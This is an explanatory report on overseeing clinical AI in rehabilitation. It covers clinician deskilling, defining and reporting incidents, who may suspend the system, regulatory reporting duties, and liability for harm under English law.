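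The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They had also averaged only about 180 examinations each with the AI, and several years of daily use could have a different effect.

No comparable evidence seems to exist for therapists. In *It’s a black box*, an interview study about rehabilitation after knee ligament injury, some physiotherapists feared that relying on technology could undermine their core skills. They also said that being present helped them notice hesitation or fear that the equipment missed. These are opinions, and the study did not measure the physiotherapists' skill. Colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to therapy because spotting a polyp is a brief visual task, while a therapist also uses touch and conversation over several weeks.

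If clinicians record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, as the review routine requires, the service can use those judgements to track whether their unaided accuracy is falling, with little extra work. Each therapist could also plan treatment for a few patients a month without the software. This would keep their planning skills in use and let the service carry on if it had to switch the software off.

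### What counts as an incident, and who can stop the system

Staff should report a case as an incident if a patient suffered harm to which the system may have contributed, or if the system did something outside its agreed limits. Examples include an exercise above the therapist's cap, an alert that never arrived, a score based on another patient's blood test, and an update that nobody approved. Staff should also report near misses, because the same fault could harm another patient. A wrong prediction isn't necessarily an incident. The infection model is expected to miss 4 of every 20 infections, and reporting each one would make the more important reports harder to find.

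Whoever notices a problem should be able to stop the system without waiting for a meeting. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Shared accountability may improve evaluation, but a committee that meets monthly can't switch off a robot between meetings. The division of responsibility below is based on clinical reasoning.

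| Who | What they can stop | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The patient or anyone in the room | The session | A therapist checks the patient |
| The treating clinician | The AI for that patient | Fixed settings or ordinary care |
| The senior clinician on duty | The AI on the ward, at any hour | Staff return to manual checks |
| The clinical lead | The AI across the service | Restart only after someone has found and fixed the cause |

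Suspending a system can also cause harm. If nurses have stopped screening for sepsis because a model does it, switching off the model leaves patients unscreened. The lead should write down and rehearse the replacement for each system. For a home programme, the safest default is usually keeping the patient at the last level the therapist approved, unless that level is the suspected problem.

NHS Resolution recommends setting thresholds for drift in advance, along with a process for escalating problems and rules on who may change the thresholds. These rules matter because a busy team may be tempted to relax a threshold that keeps triggering reviews.

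Reports go first to the hospital's own incident system and to the vendor, which may be able to warn other customers. In the UK, if the software is a medical device, the hospital should also report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS Resolution wants to hear early about any potential claim for avoidable harm involving AI. In the United States, hospitals and nursing homes must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused a death. They normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These requirements don't apply to software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device.

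UK reporting should become stricter. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says the Commission wants more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report deteriorating performance, a better Yellow Card scheme, and fines for companies that break the rules. MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) adds that professionals should find it easier to give feedback. These changes are not yet in force, so a hospital should write the vendor's duty to report problems into the contract.

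### Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain how existing law applies when AI causes unintended harm. The statement is authoritative guidance, but courts have yet to decide the main questions. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to clinical negligence.

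The clinician must meet the usual standard, which is care that a responsible body of professionals would support and that stands up to logical analysis. A therapist who doesn't understand the software or fails to check its output properly may be found negligent. Failing to use an effective AI tool could also be negligent in some cases. If the clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the claim against them will probably fail.

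The institution has a duty to its patients that it can't delegate. An NHS trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, and it is also liable for its employees' negligence. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the consultation draft of the statement omitted this point. NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating organisation far more likely than claims against a developer.

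The vendor may have to repay some or all of the compensation if the contract requires it or a court orders a contribution. A patient may find it harder to sue the vendor directly. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, and software on its own doesn't fit the Act's definition of a product well. A rehabilitation robot with built-in AI would probably count as a product, but an exercise app or an infection model might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that definition.

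Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) argues that this gap could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective system, and calls for a law that classes AI as a product. Medical Protection represents clinicians, so it has a stake in the issue, but the concern is reasonable. It is most pressing for clinicians in private practice, who rely on their own insurance or indemnity. NHS Resolution's scheme covers negligence claims over NHS care, even when an employee used AI in an unapproved way. It doesn't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

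Suppose a vendor's update removes the cap on a home exercise and a patient tears a tendon. A therapist who had set a sensible cap and reviewed the results on schedule would have a good defence. The patient would probably claim against the trust, which could then try to recover the money from the vendor. If the trust had ignored three earlier reports of the same fault, it might have to pay much more of the compensation itself.

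The patient would also have to prove that the mistake caused the injury. Clyde & Co point out that this may be difficult if nobody can reproduce the result that proper use of the AI would have given. If the inputs, the version and the therapist's limits are on file, an expert could rerun that night's calculation and see whether the old version would have kept the exercise below the cap.
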